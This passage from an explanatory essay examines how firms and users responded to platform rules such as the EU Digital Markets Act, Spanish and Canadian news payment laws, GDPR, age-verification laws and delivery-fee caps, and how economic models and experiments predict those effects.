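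There does not yet seem to be an independent study of the browser screens, as there is of the Android one. Researchers could do one fairly easily by comparing browser shares on iPhones in the EU with those in Britain, Switzerland and Norway. They would have to treat the first year separately because Apple changed the design of its screen. The Commission suspected that the original screen kept users from making a real choice and investigated it from March 2024 until April 2025, when it closed the case because of the redesign. The Commission considers it too early to judge the full impact.

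### Why one rule had such different effects

A flight comparison site sells access to the same tickets as Google Flights, so a visible link may be all it needs to win a visitor. A mapping service has to match Google's coverage and reviews, which few do. The maps change removed an advantage Google had but did not add links to rivals, so we cannot tell from its null result whether a list of rival maps would have worked.

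Hotels differ from both because Google's hotel unit competed with Booking.com for travellers comparing prices, but also let hotels show their own price next to Booking.com's. The DMA protects both hotels and rival comparison services from unfair treatment, and a change that helps one can hurt the other. Airlines avoided much of this conflict because Google gave them a separate unit that links to their websites and lists the cheapest flight first.

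Comparison services told the Commission that Google was obscuring and complicating its search page to delay compliance, while associations of hotels, airlines and merchants said that the changes had cut their visibility and made them more dependent on intermediaries. Small hospitality businesses reported falls of 20% to 30% in web traffic or direct sales. Both complaints could be accurate if users' attention went to adverts or other parts of Google. The Commission said in April 2026 that it had not endorsed any part of Google's solution, and that a page could comply and still serve users well. An experiment by Kim and Luca (2019) gives some support to this last point, since users preferred Google results with reviews from several platforms to results with only Google's own.

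On 23 July 2026 the European Commission decided that Google's redesigned search page broke the law and fined the company €460 million. *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026) finds that Google still favoured its own services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places (including Google Maps), translation, sports results and games. The Commission dates the breach to March 2024, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). In March 2025 Google had told the Commission that it had made no further changes since March 2024.

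Every study of the redesigned page described here therefore measured a design that the Commission later found unlawful. Supporters of the DMA can fairly attribute the maps result and the hotels' losses to Google's choices rather than the rule. But the rule left those choices to Google, and the Commission took 28 months to reject them, so the results from that period are part of the rule's practical effect. They are weak evidence of what a compliant page would do.

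The decision also affects how useful a page can be. Rijo reports that, for searches that lead to a purchase, the Commission treats a unit as a separate service once it lets users filter and compare offers on the results page, but treats a plain list of links as part of search. Google can reduce its legal risk by making its own units plainer, but that means removing features such as filters and price calendars, which PhocusWire's article says hotel guests have lost. Google could instead give rivals units with equivalent features, which would take more space.

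Google had 60 days to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros* (2026). It rolled out a second redesign in September. According to Southern's *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (2026), the redesign changed the units for comparison sites and added units for suppliers in searches for hotels, flights, transport and products. According to Mehta's *Google Search is being forced to change* (2026), services such as Expedia and Booking.com can now appear before Google's own, and Google says the result is worse for users.

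The supplier units could restore some of the visits that hotels lost, because they raise the share of users who go directly to a hotel's website. But they still share the top of the page with the booking sites. On the day of the July decision, a coalition of rail, airline and hospitality groups welcomed the finding but warned in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that the practical details of compliance remained unresolved.

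## Products withheld and costs passed on

Google redesigned its search page in response to the self-preferencing rule and kept its search engine running in Europe. Other firms have withheld a product from the regulated market, or kept selling it and passed the cost of the rules on to customers. Users can also switch to a service that ignores the rule.

### Payment for news in Spain and Canada

A firm has reason to pull out when

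C > π

where π is the profit the product would earn in that market and C is the cost of complying there. C includes engineering work, any payments the rule demands, and whatever the firm loses by opening the product to rivals.

In 2014 Spain passed a copyright reform that made news aggregators, which list headlines and short extracts from many newspapers, pay for them. Google News carried no adverts and earned nothing directly, so almost any fee was too much. Google closed the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014, shortly before the law took effect, and Yahoo and Bing also closed theirs. Germany had a similar law, but Google News stayed there. Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, trace the difference to free licences, which German law allowed and Spanish law did not. Members of the German publishers' main trade association let Google use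 their extracts for free. Smaller German aggregators, such as GMX and Web.de, got no free licence and cut back or closed.

Athey and colleagues measured the effect of the Spanish closure with browsing records from more than 100,000 people who used Microsoft products. They matched former Google News users with non-users who read the same news once the closure had settled, whereas researchers usually match groups on their behaviour before an event. Nobody in Spain had Google News by then, so the matched people presumably had the same tastes. Any difference in their reading before the closure would then be due to Google News.

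By this measure, the closure cut former users' news reading by about 20%, counting Google's own news page, and their page views on publishers' sites by 10%. Small publishers bore most of the loss. Large publishers gained home page views but lost article views, with no significant change in their total views. Former users also read less breaking news and less about subjects their favourite papers covered poorly.

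Calzada and Gil (2016) studied the same event in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, using total visits to each news site. The published version estimates that daily visits to Spanish outlets fell by 8% to 14%. Athey and colleagues see this as confirming their own estimate of 10%, but theirs applies only to people who had used Google News. If those people accounted for a third of all page views, a 10% fall among them would reduce total views by just 3.3%. Calzada and Gil's estimate therefore implies either a larger loss per former user or some loss from another cause. The direction of the effect is not in much doubt, because a dispute that kept Associated Press articles off Google News for about seven weeks also reduced visits to news sites.

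Spain's law is one of the few clear cases of a rule that had the opposite of its intended effect. Lawmakers wanted aggregators to pay publishers, but small publishers lost readers and got no payment from Google News. However, large publishers lost little traffic, and neither study measured publishers' income. Google News returned in 2022, after Spain let publishers negotiate individually.

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required the largest platforms to pay publishers for news. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada from August 2023, so it owed nothing. Removing news makes a search engine much worse but does little harm to a social feed.

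A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated that the country's news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. Engagement doesn't measure visits or income, so the estimate can't show whether the act left publishers worse off overall. That depends on whether Google's money outweighs what Facebook's readers were worth to them.

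Companies can also respond to a rule by withdrawing the product it was meant to improve. Markeviciute (2026) notes in *The EU's Digital Markets Act* that Meta and Google restricted political adverts in the EU in response to a regulation on the transparency and targeting of such adverts. The regulation cannot help voters learn who paid for adverts that the platforms no longer run.

### Apple's delayed features

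The DMA requires Apple to give outside developers free access to the iPhone functions that its own services use. Apple has repeatedly responded by withholding new features from EU users.

| Feature | When Apple gave its reason | Apple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence (its AI features), iPhone Mirroring and new SharePlay screen-sharing tools | 21 June 2024 | Uncertainty about the duty to open functions to rivals |
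| iPhone Mirroring, which shows the phone on a Mac | 24 September 2025 | No secure way to offer it on other firms' devices |
| Live Translation with AirPods | 24 September 2025 | Extra engineering to keep conversations private from other firms |
| Visited Places and Preferred Routes in Maps | 24 September 2025 | Sharing them would expose users' locations |
| Siri AI on iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch | 8 June 2026 | Any rival assistant would get access to private data and control of other apps |

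Macfarlanes' *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence* quotes Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, calling the first delay a "stunning, open declaration" that Apple was disabling competition where it was already strong. Apple's *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025) gives the company's reasons for the next three delays and warns that the list will probably get longer.

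In June 2026, Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, but delayed its launch in the EU. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), the company had offered to build a "Trusted System Agent", an intermediary through which rival assistants could safely use the same functions. It proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU immediately and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission refused. Chan's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the plan a request for an 18-month exemption. Under the plan, Siri AI could have run on European iPhones for up to 18 months before rivals had equal access.

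The two sides also disagree about whether the law stopped the launch. Apple said in 2025 that the Commission considered it illegal to offer such features before opening them to other companies. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says that nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products. Both statements hold up, because the law forbids only launches that shut rivals out. It also lets a gatekeeper take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, so the dispute is over whether Apple's safeguards go further than that. Apple's announcement describes the intermediary only in outline, so outsiders have little basis for judging this.

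Apple has to open the new functions to rival assistants only once Siri AI uses them, so it meets its duty of equal access while Siri AI stays off European iPhones. The rule has so far not changed what rivals can do on an iPhone, while European iPhone users go without Siri AI and European developers cannot test it in their iPhone apps. Rivals may gain a little indirectly, since their ordinary apps compete with an older Siri in Europe than elsewhere.

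According to Stanciuc's *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (2026), Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the matter with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, on 30 June. In early December, trend's *KI-Siri* (2026) reported that Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU and that Apple had not released its new smart-home display, Homeview, there.

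### Necessity or bargaining

A firm may withhold a product it could profitably sell, if it thinks this will get the rule changed. Launching earns it π − C. Withholding earns it B, the value of a softer rule multiplied by the chance of getting one. The firm stays out when

B > π − C

Suppose a feature is worth €300 million in the EU and compliance costs €200 million, so the firm would gain €100 million by launching. If withholding the feature has a one-in-four chance of winning a rule change worth €600 million, the expected gain from waiting, B, is €150 million, and the firm waits. Once lawmakers convince it that they will not change the rule, B falls to zero and it launches. If compliance cost €400 million instead, the firm would withhold the feature whatever lawmakers said.

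What a platform does after lawmakers give way, or refuse to, can therefore help show whether it was bargaining. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia over a planned payment law. It restored news about a week later, after the government agreed to amendments, so the block looks like successful bargaining. In Canada Meta did not get an exemption, and its news block was still in place two years later. Meta may have been bargaining at first, but by then it evidently preferred carrying no news to paying for it.

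Apple's case is harder to interpret. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), an article on a German technology site, calls the DMA a pretext. It argues that Apple could have launched a reduced version, as Google does with its Gemini assistant, and that Siri AI probably wasn't finished anyway, since many languages were missing even from the test version. The second argument is weak, because Apple made Siri AI available to EU users on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, explains that the DMA's gatekeeper duties don't cover those systems. The DMA is therefore very probably why Apple withheld the assistant from the devices the rule does cover, but Apple would have done the same if it were withholding the assistant as a bargaining tactic.

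The earlier delays are more informative. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after its American launch, and Live Translation followed that December, both while the duty was still in force. Compliance was therefore not prohibitively expensive for those features, although Apple may have needed the time to reduce the cost. iPhone Mirroring had been missing for more than a year by September 2025, which fits Apple's claim that some functions are much harder to open.

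Apple (2025) called for the DMA's repeal in its response to the Commission's consultation, on the same day that it published its list of delayed features. That shows a motive for bargaining, but a firm facing unworkable costs would also ask for repeal. Internal documents would be stronger evidence, such as an engineering estimate of what the intermediary costs or a record of when Apple decided to hold Siri AI back. The Commission can request these.

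### When users leave

A rule can also lose its effect when people avoid it by switching services. They do so when the burden of the regulated service, such as an identity check, is greater than the trouble of finding another. Whether this makes things worse depends on how many people instead give up the activity and how harmful the alternative service is.

In the best-known AI case, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 31 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April, when the service returned with new privacy notices and an age question. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who published code on GitHub. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches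 for VPNs, which route a connection through another country, and use of the anonymous Tor network both rose.

The recovery suggests that many users bypassed the block within days, so the lasting loss of output was small. Even the short-term loss is uncertain. In a later paper on over 36,000 GitHub users, the same two economists found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code just after the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Both results are for the tools of early 2023, which did far less of a programmer's work than today's do.

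Age checks on pornography sites provide better evidence, because many places adopted them at different times. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in US states that had passed such laws with synthetic controls built from states that had not. They preregistered their analysis and ran it under many reasonable specifications. Searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, fell 51%. Searches for a large site that did not comply rose 48%, and searches for VPNs rose 24%. Pornhub complied in most of these states by blocking access, so its withdrawal caused the shift in searches.

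Those percentages don't show whether total use fell, because each has a different base. If each site had 100 searches before the law, they would have 49 and 148 afterwards, and the total would barely change. If the non-complying site started with 60 instead, it would reach 89, and the total would drop from 160 to 138. If it started with 150, the total would rise. The search data also don't show users' ages. The laws aim to keep children away, and if most of those who switched sites were adults, the effect on children could be quite different.

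Britain introduced age checks on 25 July 2025. Aylo, Pornhub's owner, reported that its British traffic had fallen by 77% by October. Ofcom, the regulator, reported that visits to all pornography sites fell by nearly a third over the three months. Aylo has an interest in the comparison, since it wants age checks done on devices instead of on each site. But the gap is what one would expect if many people had moved to sites without checks. Others had turned to VPNs, which make British visitors look foreign, so both figures probably overstate the decline. The evidence suggests that the rule partly worked but pushed some users to less careful sites, though it does not show that children's exposure increased.

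### Capped commissions on food delivery

A firm that stays in the market may pass the cost of a rule on to customers the rule doesn't protect, as American banks did with account fees. During the pandemic, dozens of American cities and counties capped the commissions delivery apps could charge restaurants, often at 15% of the order.

For example, a restaurant might use a delivery app to sell a $20 meal that costs $10 to make. The app charges the restaurant a 30% commission, charges the diner a $4 fee, and spends $7 on the courier and other costs. The city then caps the commission at 15%.

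| | Before the cap | Cap, same diner fee | Cap, higher diner fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission paid by the restaurant | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| Fee paid by the diner | $4 | $4 | $6 |
| Diner's total price | $24 | $24 | $26 |
| Orders | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| App's profit | $300 | $0 | $170 |
| Restaurant's profit | $400 | $700 | $595 |

The app recovers part of its loss by raising the diner's fee, and 15 of the 100 orders are lost. The restaurant still gains, because it now earns $7 on each order instead of $4. It would be worse off only if 43 or more orders were lost. If it used its saving to cut its menu price by $2, most of the lost orders would come back, but restaurants have little reason to pass the whole saving on to diners.

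Apps did raise fees in practice. DoorDash, for instance, added a $1.50 charge to orders in Chicago and told customers that the cap was the reason. Sullivan's *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market* estimates a model of the American market and finds that caps raise profits for restaurants, the intended beneficiaries, but that diners and the apps lose more than restaurants gain.

Li and Wang found in *Regulating Powerful Platforms* that independent restaurants lost orders and revenue in cities that capped delivery app commissions, while chain restaurants gained both. Diners paid higher delivery fees, and the apps became less likely to recommend independent restaurants. Many caps covered only independents, so an app earned more from sending a diner to a chain. If the caps were meant to bring small restaurants more business, they had the opposite effect.

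The two studies can be reconciled. A restaurant with fewer orders may still earn more after commission, as the one in the table does. But the table assumes that every restaurant loses the same share of orders, and a particular restaurant can lose a far larger share if the app steers diners elsewhere. The recommendations are a functional equivalent in reverse, because after the cap removed the app's income from independents, the app withdrew the visibility that income had paid for.

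### Did lower app-store fees reach consumers?

The DMA required Apple to let developers sell outside its App Store and tell customers about cheaper offers. In March 2024 Apple offered EU developers new terms. These cut the commission for larger sellers from 30% to 17%, but added a 3% charge for using Apple's payment system and a €0.50 fee for each installation above one million a year.

The Commission and Apple disagree about who benefited. In a Q&A on its website, the Commission says that prices are lower for users who buy digital content outside the app stores, but it gives no figures. In November 2025, the consultancy Analysis Group published a study, paid for by Apple, that compared prices in the three months before and after developers moved to the new terms. The study found that developers had kept or raised the price of more than 90% of products. No comparable study with independent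 funding seems to exist.

Apple's interest is a reason for care, and so is the design, since three months is short and subscription prices change rarely. But economic theory makes the result quite believable. A developer that sells at price p, pays commission t and spends c to serve each extra customer earns

((1 − t) × p − c) × q

where q is the number sold. If q = 1,000 − 100p, the most profitable price is

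p = 5 + c / (2 × (1 − t))

A game that costs nothing to copy has c = 0, so its best price is €5 whether Apple takes 30% or nothing. The commission cuts the developer's income from every possible price by the same proportion, so the best price doesn't change. For a music service that pays €1.40 in royalties per customer, the best price is €6.00 at a 30% commission and €5.88 at 20%. In both cases, the developer keeps most of the saving from a lower commission.

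Developers might still pass on more by charging different prices depending on where the customer buys. A customer who pays €6 in the app and €5 on the developer's website has a reason to leave the App Store, much as a hotel guest has a reason to leave a booking platform once a parity clause is gone. The Analysis Group comparison followed products whose developers had changed terms, so it isn't designed to measure what users saved by buying elsewhere. Consumers could also benefit later if higher income led developers to make more or better apps.

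Low pass-through means the DMA had little or no effect on consumer prices. This is not evidence that it failed in its aim of fairer terms for developers, because that aim implies that money stays with developers. But anyone who promised lower app prices should have expected little reduction.

### Fixed costs and small firms

Some compliance costs barely depend on how many customers a firm has. A small website and a large one both need a lawyer to read the law, a person to answer requests and software to keep records. If this costs F a year and the firm has n users, the cost per user is

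F / n

If complying with a rule costs €100,000 a year, a site with 20,000 users pays €5 per user, and a site with 2 million users pays 5 cents. If both earn €3 a year per user, the small site closes, and the large one loses less than 2% of its earnings. The small site's customers may then go to the large one. This is why some AI laws apply only to firms or models above a certain size.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 to firms of every size, with some relief for small ones. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed about 4 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Many of the apps that left had few users, but it is impossible to know which of the apps that never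 launched would have become popular.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which vendors supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with tools such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the law took effect. One week after the deadline, websites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to drop small ones, and market concentration rose by 17%.

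Economists usually measure concentration by summing the squares of firms' market shares. If three vendors have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the sum is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If websites drop the smallest and the other two keep their relative sizes, the shares become 62.5% and 37.5%, and the sum rises to about 5,300. In the actual data, most of the increase came from the growing shares of Google and Facebook. Each vendor that handles personal data adds legal risk, and a website under pressure tends to keep the vendors it finds most useful. This differs slightly from the fixed cost described above, because the websites chose whom to drop.

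By the end of 2018, the websites' overall use of vendors and the concentration of the market had returned to roughly their earlier levels, although the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinised most. Data from June 2018 alone would therefore have suggested that the GDPR had permanently strengthened Google, while the December totals would have shown no effect.

By contrast, the effect on website use grew over time. In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024) studied 6,387 websites in 13 countries, comparing visits that the law covered with visits by people outside the EU to sites outside the EU. Weekly visits to the average website fell by 4.9% after three months and by 10% after 18 months. Most of the later loss came from fewer people visiting, while how often each visitor returned changed little.

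After 18 months, the smallest tenth of websites had lost 21% of their visits and the largest tenth had lost 9%, though about a quarter of all sites gained visits. The researchers doubt that consent banners are the main cause. Banners should have done most harm when websites introduced them, but the decline deepened as authorities began to issue fines. The researchers think it more likely that sites found it harder to attract new visitors with targeted advertising, and that publicity about data use put some people off. Small sites depend more on targeted advertising to be found, so their larger losses may have little to do with the fixed cost of compliance.

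These are side effects of a law meant to protect personal data, and none of the three studies puts a value on that protection. Some of the losses they measure are the protection itself. When a website drops 15% of its vendors, fewer companies learn what its visitors read. A person who leaves a site after learning how it uses data counts as a lost visit but may be glad to have left. Some of the apps that disappeared may have survived only by collecting data that their users would not have knowingly given. A full account would need to weigh the lost visits and missing apps against what people would pay to avoid that collection, which visit counts don't measure.

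## Predicting effects with economic models and experiments

Most of the measurements so far were taken after a rule took effect. A lawmaker choosing between a cap and a ban needs an estimate beforehand, called an *ex ante prediction*. Economists can build a model of the market from existing data and change the rule in the model, or they can run an experiment in which they change something for a limited group of real users and measure what those users do.

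### Simulating a fee cap

A *structural model* describes how each group in a market makes its choices, so a researcher can change a rule in the model and work out what each group would choose instead. *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market* (Sullivan, 2024) builds such a model of American food delivery and finds that commission caps help restaurants at the expense of diners and apps.

The first step is to estimate how buyers respond to fees. Sullivan used the restaurant orders of about 58,000 people in 14 large metropolitan areas in spring 2021, and each app's fees in each postcode. Comparing places with higher and lower fees shows how many orders an app loses when its fee rises by a dollar. Following the same people from order to order shows whether they switch to another app or order directly from the restaurant. Where a platform ranks its sellers, a model can estimate the effect of position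 on sales in the same way, but Sullivan's model leaves ranking out.

Next come the platform's costs, which apps do not publish. An app's profit in an area is

profit = s × (c + r × p − m)

where s is the number of orders, c the fee the diner pays, r the commission rate, p the menu price and m the app's cost per order, mostly for the courier. A small rise in c earns a little more on every order but loses the whole margin on diners who stop ordering. At the most profitable fee the two balance, which means that

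c + r × p − m = s / k

where k is the number of orders lost for each extra dollar. Suppose an app charges diners $4 and takes 30% of a $20 meal. It handles 200 orders and would lose 50 of them if it raised its fee by a dollar. Its margin must be 200 / 50 = $4, so its cost is 4 + 6 − 4 = $6 an order. The researcher never sees that cost and infers it by assuming that the app chose its fee well.

A 15% cap directly changes only r, which lowers the commission from $6 to $3. If orders keep falling by 50 per dollar, the app's most profitable fee is now $5.50. At that fee it handles 125 orders, and its profit drops from $800 to about $313. Restaurants now keep more of each sale, so they may cut menu prices or join more apps, which changes the most profitable fee again. The computer repeats these steps until nobody gains by changing anything.

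In Sullivan's simulation of a 15% cap, the combined loss to diners, restaurants and apps equals 8% of the benefit that diners and restaurants get from the apps. The result depends heavily on which responses the model allows. If restaurants could not change their menu prices, the loss to diners would be 6.1 times as large and the gain to restaurants 3.8 times as large. (The draft has "consumer gains and restaurant losses" here, evidently the wrong way round.)

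Sullivan also compared places with and without caps directly, and the model's estimates were close to the results. This is reassuring, but it doesn't test a forecast, because many cities already had caps in spring 2021 and the model's estimates of how diners react to fees came partly from the differences those caps had created.

*Fee Optimality in a Two-Sided Market* (Sullivan, 2025) finds that commissions are nearly twice the level that would maximize total welfare, while diners' fees are about right. This is consistent with the earlier result if a cap moves commissions toward their best level but pushes diners' fees away from theirs. The 2024 paper supports this explanation because it finds that capping both charges could raise total welfare, although restaurants might lose as diners moved from commission-free direct orders to the apps. For platforms with price parity clauses, *Regulating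 Platform Fees under Price Parity* (Gomes and Mantovani, 2025) proposes capping the platform's net fee at the value of the information it provides to others in the market.

### Airbnb's pricing tool

Airbnb offers hosts a tool called Smart Pricing, which sets their nightly prices. Airbnb says the tool aims to maximise the host's revenue. Hanazawa (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform*, simulated what would happen in Tokyo if Airbnb instead set the tool to maximise its own commission, which is 3% of what all its hosts earn.

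The two aims lead to different prices. Suppose a host gets ten bookings at €100 and would get eight at €110. The higher price cuts the host's revenue from €1,000 to €880, so a tool that maximizes the host's revenue keeps the price at €100. But if the two lost guests book other Airbnb homes at €100, hosts on Airbnb together earn €1,080 and Airbnb's commission rises from €30 to €32.40, so a tool that maximizes Airbnb's commission raises the price to €110.

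Hanazawa collected prices and vacancies from Airbnb and Booking.com between May and July 2024, estimated how guests choose, inferred costs as described above, and solved for new prices. In the model, Airbnb's commission revenue rose 37.7% on average. Total welfare fell 5.1%, or about 115,000 yen a day in each of Tokyo's 23 wards. Over a year, the loss would equal 14.9% of the city's vacation rental market. When Hanazawa left hotels out of the model, so that guests had fewer alternatives, commission revenue rose 50.2%.

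The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The average inferred cost of a night is about −8,000 yen, which is impossible. By the formula above, an inferred cost is too low when k is too small, that is, when the model underestimates how many guests leave when prices rise. The model would then also exaggerate how far Airbnb could raise prices. The revenue figure is puzzling too. Revenue from a fixed 3% commission can rise by 38% only if hosts' revenue does, yet profits rose by 6.5% on average for hosts using the tool and by 0.1% for other hosts. Part of the gap may arise because one figure is averaged over markets and the other over hosts. Hanazawa also had to guess which hosts used Smart Pricing by looking for low prices that changed daily.

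The 5.1% does not measure the gain from banning the practice. If the tool already works for hosts, as Airbnb says, a ban would change nothing today and would only prevent a possible future loss. If Airbnb did favour itself, the effect of a ban would depend on how Airbnb responded. The model keeps the commission at 3% and has no search ranking, so the simulated Airbnb cannot respond by charging more or by showing guests more expensive homes first.

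### When the platform can still change its matching

In *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling*, a Harvard computer science thesis, Ma (2026) gives a simulated platform more freedom. The model, from a chapter first published in 2023, has ten buyers and ten sellers. The platform can charge both groups a subscription, take a share of each sale, and choose which seller to recommend when a buyer searches. It learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) which policy earns it the most. Partway through, a shock like the pandemic makes buying elsewhere harder. Sellers who earn nothing for two periods in a row go bankrupt.

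Without regulation, the platform raised its fees during the shock, and 57% of sellers went bankrupt, about as many as with no platform. When Ma capped only the platform's share of each sale, at 10%, the platform raised its subscription fees. Taxing the income from one fee had a similar result. Capping every fee let more sellers survive and the market recover fully after the shock. But the regulator had to know the right level for each cap, and the platform could not change its recommendations.

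Ma then froze the fees at the level the platform would have chosen without a shock, and let it learn new recommendations. The platform mostly recommended sellers who had earned the least so far, as long as they suited the buyer reasonably well, rather than those who paid it most. Compared with always recommending the closest match under the same frozen fees, this raised the platform's revenue by 8% and total welfare by nearly 2%, and cut bankruptcies from 44% of sellers to 34%.

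The platform did this because struggling sellers who survive keep paying their subscriptions. American delivery apps earned their money from restaurants mainly through commission on each order, so they could use the same freedom quite differently. Li and Wang's finding that apps recommended independent restaurants less once cities capped their commissions suggests that they did. Ma's simulated market is also tiny, and its numbers do not come from any real market. The simulation shows that freedom over matching can help or hurt, depending on the incentives the remaining fees create, but it does not show what a real platform would do.

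These models can predict only the responses that their authors include. A model of the French ban on parity clauses that let booking sites change only their commission would have predicted that hotels would undercut the sites online, because the sites in the model could not demote them for it. Likewise, a model of WhatsApp that let Meta only admit or exclude rival assistants would have predicted that a ban on exclusion would solve the problem, and would have missed the fee for each message. Good data cannot make up for a functional equivalent that the model leaves out. Sullivan's model has no recommendations, so it could not have produced the steering that Li and Wang found. That probably matters less for the cap Sullivan simulated, which covers all restaurants, than for caps that exempt chains.

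Researchers can add the settings the real platform controls and report how each one changes the answer, as Sullivan did with menu prices, but they can only add settings they have thought of.

### Testing a remedy on real users

Models also need estimates of how people would respond to a change that has never happened before, such as a new default. An experiment can measure this directly. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied why about nine in ten Americans searching on a desktop computer use Google. People may find switching too much trouble, underestimate alternatives they haven't tried, or not pay attention.

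In March and April 2024 the researchers recruited 2,354 people through an online survey panel and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. Of these, 1,461 met the study's conditions and kept it for two months. The researchers assigned Google users to groups at random:

| Group | What happened | Bing's share of searches about a month or more later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Instructions about bookmarks | About 1% |
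| Active choice | Chose a search engine, with help to set it up | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then chose | 22% |
| Changed default | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left alone | 40% |

Each step isolates one cause. The active-choice group could switch easily and had to pay attention, yet hardly anyone left Google, so the effort of switching explains very little. The paid-trial group faced the same choice after using Bing, and the difference of about 20 percentage points comes from their experience with it. Two thirds of those who stayed with Bing and answered an exit survey said it was better than they had expected. The changed-default group had also tried Bing, but nobody asked them to choose afterwards. Their extra 18 points come mostly from people who never got round to switching back. The researchers estimate that 34% of users never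 pay attention to the choice.

They then put these results into a model of the American desktop market and simulated several rules:

| Rule | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| All users choose, in Chrome and Microsoft Edge | 89.1% | $5.47 |
| Bing as the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | $0.06 |
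| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |

A choice screen in Chrome would shift only 1.3 percentage points of market share, almost no effect. Making everyone choose a search engine would slightly raise Google's share, because some Edge users prefer Google and use Bing only because it is the default. That is the opposite of what a rule meant to weaken Google should do, but the rule would work if its aim is to give people the search engine they want.

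The first version of *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) appeared in January 2025, 15 months before the European Commission said it was too early to judge its own choice screens. The paper's forecast agrees with Decarolis and colleagues' finding that the earlier choice screen on Android phones in the EU reduced Google's share only slightly. It is also compatible with the large gains that small browser makers reported, because a screen that moves half a percentage point of the market can double the users of a browser that started with half a percent.

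The experiment is a limited guide to Europe. It covered only desktop computers, its participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and switching may be harder on a phone. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google. The simulations of the rules also leave out any response by Google. The researchers think a response, such as a new design or fewer adverts, would probably make the effects on market share even smaller.

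### Tests that platforms run themselves

Outside researchers can also test changes in ranking. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to rearrange Google's results and measured how people's clicks changed. But such studies are usually small, so their estimates can be imprecise. Allcott and colleagues estimated that reversing the order of Bing's results for some users cut Bing's share by 3.4 points, with a plausible range of zero to 9 points.

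A platform can measure small effects by showing different pages to millions of randomly chosen users. If 30% of searchers click through to a hotel and each page is shown to a million people, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.1 percentage points. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed a test in which a search engine made adverts less prominent for some of 3.3 million American users. Users preferred the more prominent adverts. Newer websites were more likely to advertise, so adverts may have helped people find them. A rule that shrank search adverts to please users could therefore have backfired, at least on that search engine.

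Google's hotel test had the same advantage of scale, but outsiders could not check it. Before relying on such a test, a regulator would have to agree the designs and outcomes with the platform before the test begins. Otherwise the platform could test an unattractive version of the rule, or measure ten outcomes and publish only the worst. The *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) is dated 25 January 2024, nearly two months before recruitment began, and the final plan included mock-ups of the main tables. Allcott and colleagues later restricted the sample for one analysis, and readers can compare the change with the original version.

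The regulator or an independent researcher also needs the underlying data. Hanazawa had to guess which Airbnb hosts used the pricing tool because Airbnb's records weren't available. Some users must stay on the old design throughout the test, and the regulator has to permit this if the law already requires the new one. The test must also last long enough for behaviour to settle. Among people who accepted $10 to switch to Bing for two days, Bing's share was 66% after a week and 46% after two months, so a platform that stopped the test after a week would have reported a much bigger effect.

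Randomly assigning users also fails when businesses respond to the change. If a new search page leads hotels to change their prices, users who see the old page get the new prices too, so the test finds no effect on price. A *staged roll-out* avoids this problem by introducing the change in some regions first and comparing them with regions that do not have it yet. American commission caps spread in stages, but each city decided for itself, and denser, better-educated and more Democratic places were more likely to adopt one. A regulator could choose the order of regions at random so that these differences would not affect which went first.

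### What short tests miss

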